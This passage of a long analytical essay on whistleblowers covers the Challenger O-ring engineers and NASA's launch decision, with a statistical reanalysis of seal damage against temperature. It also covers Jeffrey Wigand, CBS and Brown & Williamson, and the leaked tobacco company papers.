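Supporters of the engineers can argue that the resignations made the initiative look like a serious threat, and that legislators passed milder laws to head it off. The sequence of events fits this argument, and legislators could have feared the engineers' influence on voters even if the engineers changed few votes. If the argument is right, the engineers could deserve credit for the laws, even though the laws may have contributed to the initiative's defeat.

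The evidence for each half of this account is weak. Environmental Law Reporter offered no poll to support its suggestion that the bills swayed undecided voters. Pacific Gas and Electric's view that voters found the initiative too drastic is consistent with that suggestion, but they could have thought so without knowing about the bills, which were six days old on the day of the vote. RAND's summary suggests a simpler explanation, that most people approved of nuclear power and voted accordingly.

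The initiative was already giving legislators a motive to prepare an alternative, and the assembly's committee on resources, land use and energy published its own review of nuclear power in May 1976. The content of the laws also suggests that the three engineers had little influence on them. The engineers were experts in control systems, control rooms and devices for containing radiation, whereas the two binding laws dealt with reprocessing and waste. Waste was already one of the initiative's two main subjects, and the RAND survey found it to be the concern most closely tied to public attitudes. Of the three bills, the one closest to the engineers' expertise called for a study of underground reactors and imposed no restrictions.

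Legislative records could show whether members introduced the three bills before 2 February. If they did, the resignations could not have prompted the bills, though they might still have helped them pass. Without evidence that the engineers changed legislators' positions, the initiative is much more likely than the resignations to have produced the laws.

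## The Challenger engineers before and after the accident

Unlike the General Electric engineers, who warned about a whole industry, Morton Thiokol's engineers warned that one rubber seal might fail on one cold morning. The loss of *Challenger* proved them right about fifteen hours after their main teleconference with NASA began. Their case is therefore a good test of what a correct warning can achieve before the harm occurs.

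### How the joint was meant to seal

Workers stacked each booster's four main segments at the launch site, so engineers called the connections field joints. A steel tongue on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and 177 steel pins held them together, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. Two O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, circled the joint, with putty between them and the burning fuel.

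The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, explained that the seal depended on timing. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the putty outwards, which compressed the air in front of it and drove the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. The same pressure also widened the gap. If the ring moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it and burn away the rubber. Engineers called the leak blow-by and the burning erosion. The second ring was a backup.

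A test in 1977 cast doubt on that backup. Engineers pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure and found that the joint bent open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident could find no reply to either memo.

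NASA and Thiokol fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring no longer worked as a backup once the motor reached 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure, but the shuttle kept flying. Ray had identified the weakness more than eight years before the accident.

### Boisjoly's memo

Cold became part of the argument in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after exceptionally cold weather in Florida. The air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but Thiokol calculated that the seals were still at 53°F. In two joints, hot gas had passed the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment that Arnold Thompson, another Thiokol engineer, ran a few weeks later. He squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed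 in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly warned in a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that lives were at risk. He was alarmed by a flight on which the first O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and gas eroded the second. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. The memo did not mention cold. Boisjoly complained that an unofficial team set up to solve the problem was "essentially nonexistent" and asked for a full-time one, but he did not ask anyone to stop flying.

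Boisjoly got much of what he asked for. Thiokol formed a seal task force with five full-time members, including him, and at NASA's request prepared a summary of the seal problems for headquarters in August. NASA decided to keep flying during the redesign because waiting for a new joint would have delayed flights by about two years. In September Boisjoly asked for information that might reveal the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but according to Robison and colleagues, nobody supplied it. Boisjoly was one of the paper's four authors, so this account is partly his own testimony.

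### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature might drop to 18°F overnight. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F. McDonald, who represented the company at the launch site in Florida, told Ebeling to involve Lund and said this "should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Boisjoly argued that a cold ring would be harder and would seal more slowly, and later compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Lund then recommended that NASA not launch until the rings were at least as warm as on the January 1985 flight, 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. He later recalled objecting that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and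 that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April, though he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard him say so. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Both men gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They relied on the second ring and on tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed.

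Lund later explained his change of mind to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not.

At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, read out a recommendation to launch. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, so Hardy, listening in Alabama, heard no objection. Boisjoly, who had stayed silent, testified that he had done all he could and that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves. McDonald kept arguing in Florida. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if anything went wrong he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and he was told that the decision was not his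 concern.

The engineers came close to stopping the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, both testified that fuller information would have changed their position, but few officials would have said otherwise after seven deaths. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it the night before the launch. If Lund had stood by his recommendation, NASA would probably have waited.

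### How strong the evidence was

During the teleconference, NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he had no data to do so. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later showed that the flight records contained enough data for an estimate. Their 1989 paper, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, covers 23 flights before the accident and counts how many of the first rings in the shuttle's six field joints, three on each booster, showed erosion or blow-by.

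They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event varies with another quantity, in this case temperature. If *p* is the probability that any one ring shows damage and *t* is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of damage, so if the right-hand side equals *x*, the probability of damage is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). At 70°F, *x* is 5.085 − 8.092 = −3.007, which gives a probability of about 5 per cent. At 31°F, the temperature usually given for *Challenger*'s launch, *x* is 5.085 − 3.584 = 1.501, which gives about 82 per cent. Each ten-degree fall in temperature roughly triples the odds.

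| Temperature | *x* | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | −3.585 | 3% | 0.2 |
| 70°F | −3.007 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 53°F | −1.042 | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 1.501 | 82% | 4.9 |

The last row is the least certain. No earlier flight had been colder than 53°F, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps the same shape for another 22 degrees. Temperature may not have been the only cause. Junker (1998) points out that technicians tested the seals for leaks at higher pressures as the programme went on, which may itself have increased the damage. The result also depends on what counts as damage. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* found that two textbooks use different figures for the same flights, apparently because they count slightly different things.

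Several shuttle flights had returned safely with damaged rings. Dalal and his co-authors estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. If the true figure at 31°F was close to 13 per cent, *Challenger* was more likely to survive than not. Had it landed safely, the engineers would still have been right to oppose the launch, but their next warning would have been harder to believe.

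### Would a better chart have persuaded NASA?

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about the display of evidence, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he pointed out that none of the 13 charts they prepared for the teleconference showed damage against temperature for all the flights. The engineers compared the flight at 53°F with one at 75°F that had also had blow-by, which made it easy for NASA to reply that temperature was not the cause. Tufte plotted every flight on a single graph and claimed that with such a graph "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

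A graph of only the flights with damage shows damage in both warm and cold conditions. The link with cold appears when the flights without damage are included. In the data that Dalal and his co-authors used, all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed graphs with and without the undamaged flights, and concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link.

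Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph, because they had ring temperatures for only two flights and had never received the launch temperatures Boisjoly requested. They accused Tufte of mixing ring temperatures with air temperatures, and of scoring overall damage when the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The blackened grease on the 53°F flight covered as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference, while the grease on the 75°F flight was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees.

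They also thought Tufte had misunderstood the recommendation. The engineers would have preferred to ground the shuttle until someone found and fixed the fault, but they had lost that argument in August. After that, they could only advise against flying in conditions outside their experience, which meant temperatures below 53°F.

This is a good defence of the engineers' conduct, but it does not settle whether the graph would have changed the decision. Mulloy had some evidence that the rings would hold. They had held in four test firings on the ground at calculated temperatures of 47°F to 50°F, and in two laboratory tests at 30°F, although those used a test device instead of a real joint. He also believed that the second ring would seal if the first one leaked, and a graph of past damage would not have refuted that. But Lund had recommended against launching and then struggled to defend his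 position, and a clear trend might have helped him hold it even if it did not persuade Mulloy. Robison and colleagues themselves accept that the presentation could have been better.

### Overruled engineers or a danger that had become normal

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She argued that over several years engineers and managers had come to accept, through the proper reviews, damage that the original design did not allow for. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people who approved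 the launch were following the rules as they understood them.

The commission's own evidence supports much of this. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found erosion 0.053 inches deep, and engineers began to judge later damage by whether it was worse than that. Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it left erosion out of its anomaly reports to senior shuttle managers. In July 1985 NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of the seals, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. The engineers also took part in this process. Boisjoly told the commission that tests showing the rings sealed in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

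Vaughan's account explains why NASA demanded such strong proof that night, but it is less convincing on why Thiokol reversed its advice within half an hour without any new tests. Mason said the discussion had shown how important the tests on cut rings were, and that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, and pressure from the customer seems the better explanation for his change of mind.

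The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers simply overruled their engineers, a way for the engineers to reach the launch director might have saved the crew. But the director might have dismissed their warning too if everyone had come to regard the danger as normal. Even so, a direct call might well have worked, because Thomas and the two most senior shuttle managers had not known about the launch constraint or the waivers and so had not spent months getting used to them.

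### After the accident

McDonald's interruption on 10 February led the Rogers Commission to look closely at the teleconference. Its transcripts show that it questioned him, Boisjoly, Thompson, Lund and Mason on both 14 and 25 February. McDonald acknowledged to the commission that the data had not been conclusive, but said they had shown "things going in the wrong direction".

Investigators did not need his testimony to find the faulty joint. Film showed smoke coming from the right-hand booster less than a second after ignition and a flame near the same place later in the flight, and salvage teams recovered pieces of the joint with holes burned through them. Even without his testimony, those findings and the seven deaths would have forced NASA to ground the fleet and redesign the joint. The shuttle did not fly again until 29 September 1988. The new joint had a third O-ring, a metal lip to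 limit how far the gap could open, and heaters to keep the seals warm.

The testimony had more influence on what the commission said about management. Without it, the commission might have treated the accident mainly as an engineering failure. Instead it devoted a chapter to the launch decision and called for changes in how NASA managed the shuttle and passed on concerns. It also recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA. The engineers deserve only part of the credit for that recommendation. The commission noted that nobody had invited a safety specialist to the teleconference, but it also found other weaknesses in NASA's safety programme.

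NASA also reviewed its list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. In May 1987 it showed a National Academies committee a method for ranking these parts. The committee had some concerns but called the method a significant step forward. But in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, published in The Scientist that year, Boisjoly said that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach to risk.

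Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, responded with a resolution that threatened to exclude the company from future NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers. Thiokol backed down and promoted McDonald to run the booster redesign. The company was vulnerable to the threat because it depended heavily on NASA, which had originally valued the booster contract at about $800 million. This dependence had also made Thiokol's managers reluctant to disappoint Marshall the night before the launch.

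Congress did less for Boisjoly. He testified to the House Committee on Science and Technology in June 1986, during its own investigation of the accident. He did not resume his aerospace career. His curriculum vitae, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, refers to a "destroyed career" and an industry blackball. He became a self-employed forensic engineer and gave more than 550 lectures on ethics and organisational behaviour. Several engineering societies honoured him.

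## Jeffrey Wigand and the cost of speaking about tobacco

Thiokol punished McDonald only after he testified, but Brown & Williamson used a contract to try to stop Jeffrey Wigand from talking about the company before he had criticised it in public. When he spoke anyway, the company sued him and paid investigators to look into his past. The contract delayed his television interview by about six months. The investigation hurt him personally but probably did the company more harm than good.

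### From head of research to schoolteacher

Wigand had worked in health care and biotechnology for nearly 20 years when he joined Brown & Williamson in January 1989. He said the company hired him to help develop a less harmful cigarette. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), a Vanity Fair profile, reported that he earned $300,000 a year and ran a department of 243 people. Brenner spent days with Wigand during the dispute and her article is sympathetic to him, although she also interviewed the company's spokesmen.

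About nine months after joining, Wigand met scientists from the company's British parent, BAT, in Vancouver. By his account, they discussed safer cigarettes, and a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, then cut those discussions from the minutes. Wigand also said Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, told him to drop the subject because selling a safer cigarette would imply the others were unsafe. In late 1992 he read a federal report that coumarin, which the company still used in its pipe tobacco, caused tumours in rats and mice, and he asked the company to remove it. Brown & Williamson fired him on 24 March 1993, two months after it named Sandefur chief executive.

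Wigand's appraisals had been good for three years and poor in the fourth, which is consistent with both the company's claim that his work had declined and his own claim that he had started asking awkward questions.

When Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for discussing his severance terms, it cut off his family's health insurance, which covered a daughter with spina bifida. He got the insurance back by signing the lifelong confidentiality agreement. He told Brenner that if the company had left him alone, he "probably would have gone away" and found another job. He said this in hindsight, but he had been looking for work through a recruiter at the time and had never campaigned against smoking.

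Lowell Bergman, a producer for *60 Minutes*, first approached Wigand because he needed a chemist to explain roughly 1,000 pages he had received on Philip Morris's research into cigarettes less likely to start fires. CBS paid Wigand $12,000 for this work. Because of the agreement, Wigand refused for more than a year to discuss Brown & Williamson publicly, but during that time he advised the Food and Drug Administration, which promised to protect his identity. He reportedly coached its commissioner, David Kessler, on ammonia additives before Kessler testified to Congress in June 1994.

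Wigand had also given Brown & Williamson sworn testimony it could quote against him. In a Justice Department deposition on cigarette fires, he said that nobody could make a safe cigarette and that, as far as he knew, the company had never committed fraud. He later said he had been worried about the agreement and had followed advice from the company's legal department.

### The legal threat to CBS

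The *60 Minutes* correspondent Mike Wallace interviewed Wigand on camera in August 1995. On 12 September Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, warned Wallace, Bergman and their superiors that the network could be at "a grave, grave risk". In early November CBS management forbade them to broadcast the interview. The film *The Insider* later dramatised the decision.

Kaden was worried about *tortious interference with contract*, a legal claim against an outsider who improperly causes someone to break a contract. Companies mostly use it against competitors. The modern form dates from an English case of 1853, *Lumley v. Gye*, in which a theatre operator had persuaded a singer to break her contract with another theatre. Chasteen (1998), in *In Search of a Smoking Gun*, applied the claim to CBS. Brown & Williamson would have had to show that:

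1. it had a contract with Wigand, even one that a court might not enforce against him;
2. CBS knew about the contract and knew that an interview would break it;
3. CBS induced him to break it, for which persuasion could be enough;
4. CBS intended the breach or knew that it was substantially certain to follow;
5. the interference was improper, after the court had weighed CBS's conduct and motives against the interests of the company and the public;
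6. the company lost something as a result.

The company could probably have proved the first two points easily, since Wigand had given CBS a copy of the agreement. Inducement was more open to argument. CBS would have had a good defence if Wigand had offered the programme his story, but Bergman had pursued him for weeks and then telephoned him at midnight. Shepard (1996), in *Fighting Back*, reported that several lawyers thought CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value for breaking his contract. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that CBS had paid him a consulting fee and promised to protect him financially in a libel suit and to broadcast nothing without his approval. CBS could still have argued that he was already eager to talk and would have broken the agreement anyway.

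Truth would not have been a complete defence for CBS against a claim of tortious interference. To win a libel case, a company as prominent as Brown & Williamson would have had to prove that a statement was false and that CBS knew this or recklessly ignored it. Tortious interference has no such requirement, and Wigand's confidentiality agreement barred him from giving even an accurate account of the company's private business.

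Truth could still have helped CBS at the fifth step, because a court may give less protection to a contract that hides a danger to public health. Chasteen thought this argument should succeed and that the First Amendment should also limit the damages. On the question of damages, the Supreme Court had applied the libel standard to a claim for emotional distress in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), but in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) it refused to apply that standard to newspapers that had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret. Chasteen considered *Hustler* the better guide, because CBS had promised Brown & Williamson nothing and most of the company's losses would have come from damage to its reputation.

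Wallace told viewers that CBS management had feared a multibillion-dollar lawsuit. The one precedent on that scale was a Texas jury's order that Texaco pay the oil company Pennzoil $10.53 billion for interfering with its agreement to buy shares in Getty Oil. An appeal court had reduced the award by only $2 billion. Laurence Tisch, the chairman of CBS, had sat on Getty's board and testified in the case. Philip Morris had also sued ABC for $10 billion over a report on nicotine. ABC had recently settled by apologising for part of the report and paying about $15 million in legal fees.

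These figures exaggerate the likely cost to CBS. Pennzoil had lost a specific and very valuable deal, whereas an agreement to keep quiet has no obvious market price. Philip Morris's $10 billion was only a demand. Henry Kaufman of the Libel Defense Resource Center told Shepard that no interference claim brought after a story came out had ever succeeded. CBS therefore faced a small chance of an enormous loss, and its lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that risk. Withholding the broadcast probably limited the damages but did not remove the risk, because Wigand had already broken the agreement by giving the interview.

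### Whether the sale of CBS mattered

While CBS was deciding what to do, it was preparing to sell itself to Westinghouse for $5.4 billion, and shareholders were due to vote on the sale on 16 November. Three executives involved in the decision stood to gain from the sale: nearly $1.2 million for Kaden, $1.46 million for Eric Ober, the president of CBS News, and more than $2.1 million for Peter Lund, who ran the broadcasting division. A CBS spokesman told Shepard that the decisions had nothing to do with the merger.

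Tisch's family company, Loews, owned the cigarette maker Lorillard, which bought six brands from Brown & Williamson that November. His son Andrew, Lorillard's chairman, was one of the executives who had told Congress that nicotine was not addictive, and the *60 Minutes* report included film of that testimony. Tisch told Brenner that he knew nothing about the purchase of the brands and had read about the interview decision in the newspaper.

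These conflicts of interest are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that the merger changed the decision. A lawsuit large enough to frighten CBS's lawyers would also have frightened a buyer, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The eventual broadcast doesn't separate them either, because by then Westinghouse owned CBS and the Wall Street Journal had published much of what Wigand had to say. The best evidence would be the advice CBS received from its outside lawyer, Cameron DeVore, but Kaden refused to show DeVore's memos to Wallace.

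In PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, Wallace called the decision "inexcusable" and said the only reason for it was money. He could equally have meant the cost of losing a lawsuit or the proceeds of the sale.

### How the interview came out

On 12 November *60 Minutes* broadcast a tobacco report without Wigand. Five days later the New York Daily News, which had obtained a draft transcript, named him and printed his main allegations. CBS then promised to cover his legal costs. On 21 November Brown & Williamson sued him for theft, fraud and breach of contract. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a Kentucky judge also ordered him not to testify in Mississippi's lawsuit to recover the state's spending on smokers' medical care from the tobacco companies.

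One of Wigand's lawyers warned him that he could go to jail when he returned to Kentucky. He testified anyway at the end of November in Pascagoula, Mississippi, where about 15 tobacco company lawyers were waiting for him. His deposition was under seal, but someone leaked it to the Wall Street Journal, which published an extract on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast its interview with him on 4 February.

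The company kept Wigand's interview off the air for about six months, but a newspaper published his central allegations after three. A confidentiality agreement works best when nobody else has the information and the person who signed it has a lot to lose. By November, Wigand's claims were already public, a state was seeking his testimony and a television network was paying his legal costs.

The lawsuit continued after the broadcast. Brown & Williamson tried to obtain evidence from CBS, but a court refused because of the "strong public interest in safeguarding a viable free press", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court quashes 60 Minutes subpoenas tobacco case*. In July 1996 the company's lawyers questioned Wigand at length about a handwritten diary. In an entry dated 1991, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (1996),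 he wrote that "we are nothing but merchants of death". If the date is genuine, he already had a low opinion of the company about two years before it fired him.

### The 500-page dossier

In late November 1995 a lawyer working for Brown & Williamson recommended that it hire Terry Lenzner, head of the detective agency Investigative Group Inc., and John Scanlon, a New York public relations consultant. Lenzner's firm compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on Wigand, with sections on unlawful activity, false insurance claims, lies on his résumés, lies under oath and mental illness. It accused him of beating his wife and of shoplifting, but it also listed his return of a damaged knife to its manufacturer and an allegedly false claim for $95.20 in dry cleaning.

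Scanlon repeated the accusations to journalists, though he told Brenner that he had never met Wigand or asked him about them. In January a Louisville television station broadcast some of them, which shocked Wigand's family and his students and colleagues at the high school where he now taught for $30,000 a year. After the Wall Street Journal published the deposition, Brown & Williamson's side gave the newspaper the entire dossier.

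The Journal checked the main charges and published its findings on its front page on 1 February. According to the broadcast transcript that Lautenberg put on record, it found that many of the serious allegations rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence". Some were "demonstrably untrue", including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Gordon Smith, a lawyer speaking for the company, insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

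The newspaper did not clear Wigand of everything. He admitted to Brenner that he had left a shop with an unpaid bottle of liquor in his pocket, and said a court had dismissed the case. He and his wife gave conflicting accounts of a violent argument at home. Neither incident had any bearing on what Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine, but his contradictory testimony about safer cigarettes was relevant because he was asking people to take his word on the same subject. Wigand said his testimony had changed because he had since read the Philip Morris papers and was no longer under the same severance agreement. A short file on his sworn statements might have done him more damage than 500 pages that included matters as minor as his dry cleaning.

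The dossier had almost the opposite effect on the press from the one the company wanted. Scanlon at first had some success with his friend Don Hewitt, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, who told Wallace he had heard that Wigand was "a bad guy". But Hewitt tired of the constant accusations and decided that the campaign belonged in the report. Wallace opened the February broadcast by saying that it was now two stories, one about cigarettes and one about a company trying to destroy a man's reputation. The Justice Department began investigating Scanlon and Brown & Williamson for possible intimidation of a witness.

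The company also failed to discredit Wigand with the officials who were suing it. The attorneys general of Mississippi, Florida and Minnesota told CBS that they believed him. They needed him as a witness, so their support counts for less than the Journal's findings. In March 1996 a federal judge ruled that he could testify to a grand jury without briefing Brown & Williamson first.

Wigand had unusually strong help. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had grown rich from asbestos lawsuits and was now working on Mississippi's case, represented him without charge. Scruggs hired a private investigator, Jack Palladino, who had a staff of seven and spent seven hours going through the dossier with the Journal's reporter. A former employee without that support would have had to answer 500 pages of accusations alone, and people would probably have believed some of them.

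### What Wigand added to the documents

Some of Wigand's main claims depended more on his word than others did. The New York Times had reported on Brown & Williamson's leaked papers in June 1994. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), published in the Journal of the American Medical Association a month before Wigand's interview, introduced the University of California articles on the papers. The Wall Street Journal had also investigated ammonia, and its reporter Alix M. Freedman won a 1996 Pulitzer Prize for tobacco coverage that included the subject (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Alix M. Freedman*).

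| Wigand's claim | Other evidence | What he added |
|---|---|---|
| Executives knew nicotine was addictive | Leaked papers going back 30 years | Colleagues still described their business as nicotine delivery in 1989–93 |
| The company used ammonia to strengthen nicotine's effect | A company manual and press reports | A research chief's explanation of the purpose |
| The company kept coumarin in pipe tobacco despite the cancer risk | Company documents showing its use until at least 1992 | He had asked for its removal and heard that this would hurt sales |
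| A lawyer removed talk of safer cigarettes from the Vancouver minutes | Wells's testimony that the then chief executive wanted revised minutes | The lawyer's role and the motive |
| Sandefur ended discussion of a safer cigarette | None | The conversation itself |

Wigand had little evidence of his own about the company's early knowledge of addiction. He told Brenner that he learned about its older studies only after leaving, when he read the leaked papers. He said colleagues had told him when he was hired that the company did no such research. His new evidence was about what particular people said and did from 1989 to 1993, which made it harder for the company to dismiss the papers as old history.

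Wigand's most original claims were the hardest to check. Lawyers for the company and Sandefur said his accounts of their conversations were false. Wells denied altering the minutes and testified that the chief executive had assigned Wigand to revise them. The company said it had since removed coumarin from its pipe tobacco, but that the coumarin had never endangered smokers.

Some information that was already public may also have come from Wigand. If he did coach Kessler on ammonia in 1994, he was helping to inform Congress more than a year before he was publicly known.

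### DeNoble and Mele at Philip Morris

Unlike Wigand, Victor DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele had experimental evidence about nicotine. In the early 1980s, at Philip Morris's laboratories in Richmond, Virginia, they fitted rats with tubes that delivered nicotine into the bloodstream when the animals pressed a lever. The rats pressed it repeatedly to get more. Researchers call this self-administration and use it to test whether a drug is likely to be abused, though it does not by itself prove that people become addicted.

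The two scientists told Congress that a journal had accepted their paper on the experiments and that Philip Morris made them withdraw it in 1983. The company closed their laboratory the following year and told them to kill the animals. Their secrecy agreements then kept them from discussing the work for about a decade.

In April 1994 Henry Waxman, the California congressman whose subcommittee was investigating tobacco, asked Philip Morris to release DeNoble and Mele from their confidentiality agreements. The company agreed, and both men testified later that month. Refusing would have been awkward because the company's chief executive was testifying before the same subcommittee. The release let the two men speak without risking a lawsuit like the one Brown & Williamson later brought against Wigand. But Philip Morris had already kept their results out of a scientific journal for more than ten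 years, which probably benefited it more than the dossier on Wigand benefited Brown & Williamson.

### How other insiders fared

Tobacco insiders could also protect themselves by staying anonymous. One source for ABC's report on nicotine, an R.J. Reynolds executive nicknamed Deep Cough, kept her name secret. She avoided Wigand's ordeal, but she could not testify for ABC against Philip Morris without giving up her anonymity.

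Wigand received threats as well as lawsuits. He reported two anonymous calls threatening his children in April 1994, and in January 1996 someone left a bullet in the family's mailbox. Nobody established who was responsible. An FBI agent treated Wigand as a suspect, although Brenner reported that there was no evidence against him. Most of the thirty whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study suffered retaliation, but only four received death threats.

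Companies retaliate partly to warn other employees. Wigand told Brenner that if Brown & Williamson ruined his credibility, nobody else would come out of the tobacco industry and do what he had done. Within two months, three former Philip Morris employees had come forward. One of them, the scientist Ian Uydess, alleged in a 24-page affidavit that Philip Morris routinely adjusted nicotine levels. The campaign against Wigand did not frighten everyone, but no one knows how many people saw what happened to him and kept quiet. Even among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, who all eventually spoke, fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40 per cent.

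## Internal documents compared with personal testimony

When CBS filmed Wigand in August 1995, Congress and the press had already held thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files for more than a year, so he never had to persuade anyone without documents. Those papers had led to hearings and scientific articles, although no senior company witness had explained them in public. They probably would have had more effect without his testimony than his testimony would have had without them. General Electric's internal study of its reactors, the Reed Report of 1975, had far less effect, mainly because it did not clearly contradict what the company had told regulators.

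### How the papers left the law firm

According to The Independent's *Stealing the Truth*, Merrell Williams, a former actor and drama teacher, worked from 1988 to 1992 as a $9-an-hour clerk at a Louisville, Kentucky, law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. The firm had him index the company's confidential documents. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, choosing those he thought would show that the company had hidden what it knew about the dangers of smoking. He blamed cigarettes for his own heart disease.

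Williams eventually took the papers to Richard Scruggs, the Mississippi lawyer who later represented Wigand. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013) recounts that Scruggs and Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman. They did so on 6 May 1994, about three weeks after Brown & Williamson's chief executive had told Waxman's subcommittee under oath that nicotine was not addictive. Newspapers soon printed extracts. That month a box of copies reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who campaigned against smoking. The sender gave only the name "Mr. Butts", after a cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

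Brown & Williamson tried to get the papers back. *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that the company launched a broad search for Williams after he missed a court-ordered deposition that May. The Online Archive of California records that Alan Morrison, who had set up a public-interest law group with Ralph Nader, became one of Williams's lawyers. The company also subpoenaed members of Congress, but federal courts rejected the subpoenas because the Constitution protects legislators' work from such demands. In 1995 the company sued the University of California to recover the set that Glantz had received. A San Francisco judge ruled against the company, and the university put the papers on the internet that July.

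The papers were much harder to suppress than Wigand's interview because a congressional committee, several newspapers and a university all had copies. Even if the company had won its case in San Francisco, it would have recovered only one set of copies.

### A company's own words

The most famous of the papers is a July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, who wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." In 1994, the company's chief executive denied to Congress that nicotine was addictive.

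Glantz and his colleagues published five articles on the Brown & Williamson papers in the Journal of the American Medical Association in July 1995. The articles covered nicotine, second-hand smoke and lawyers' control of research, both inside the company and in outside projects funded by the industry. Glantz and his colleagues concluded that Brown & Williamson and its British parent had known for about thirty years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused disease. They also found that lawyers had managed the research so that it would not help smokers who sued. Glantz opposed the industry, but readers who distrusted him could check his quotations against the copies online.

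Yeaman's memo is hard to dismiss as biased. He was a senior officer writing in confidence to colleagues, with no grudge against the company and good reason to protect it. Courts reason in a similar way. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court, but one side may use the other side's own statements against it.

A company can still reply that a memo gives only its author's opinion. Bommasani and colleagues quote a tobacco executive's remark that "Doubt is our product", meaning that the industry competed by casting doubt on what the public accepted as fact. A careful reader would want to know who received the remark and what they did about it before treating it as company policy. A company can also object that a hostile reader has picked out the worst pages. That objection was reasonable for Williams's collection, since he had copied papers because they looked incriminating.

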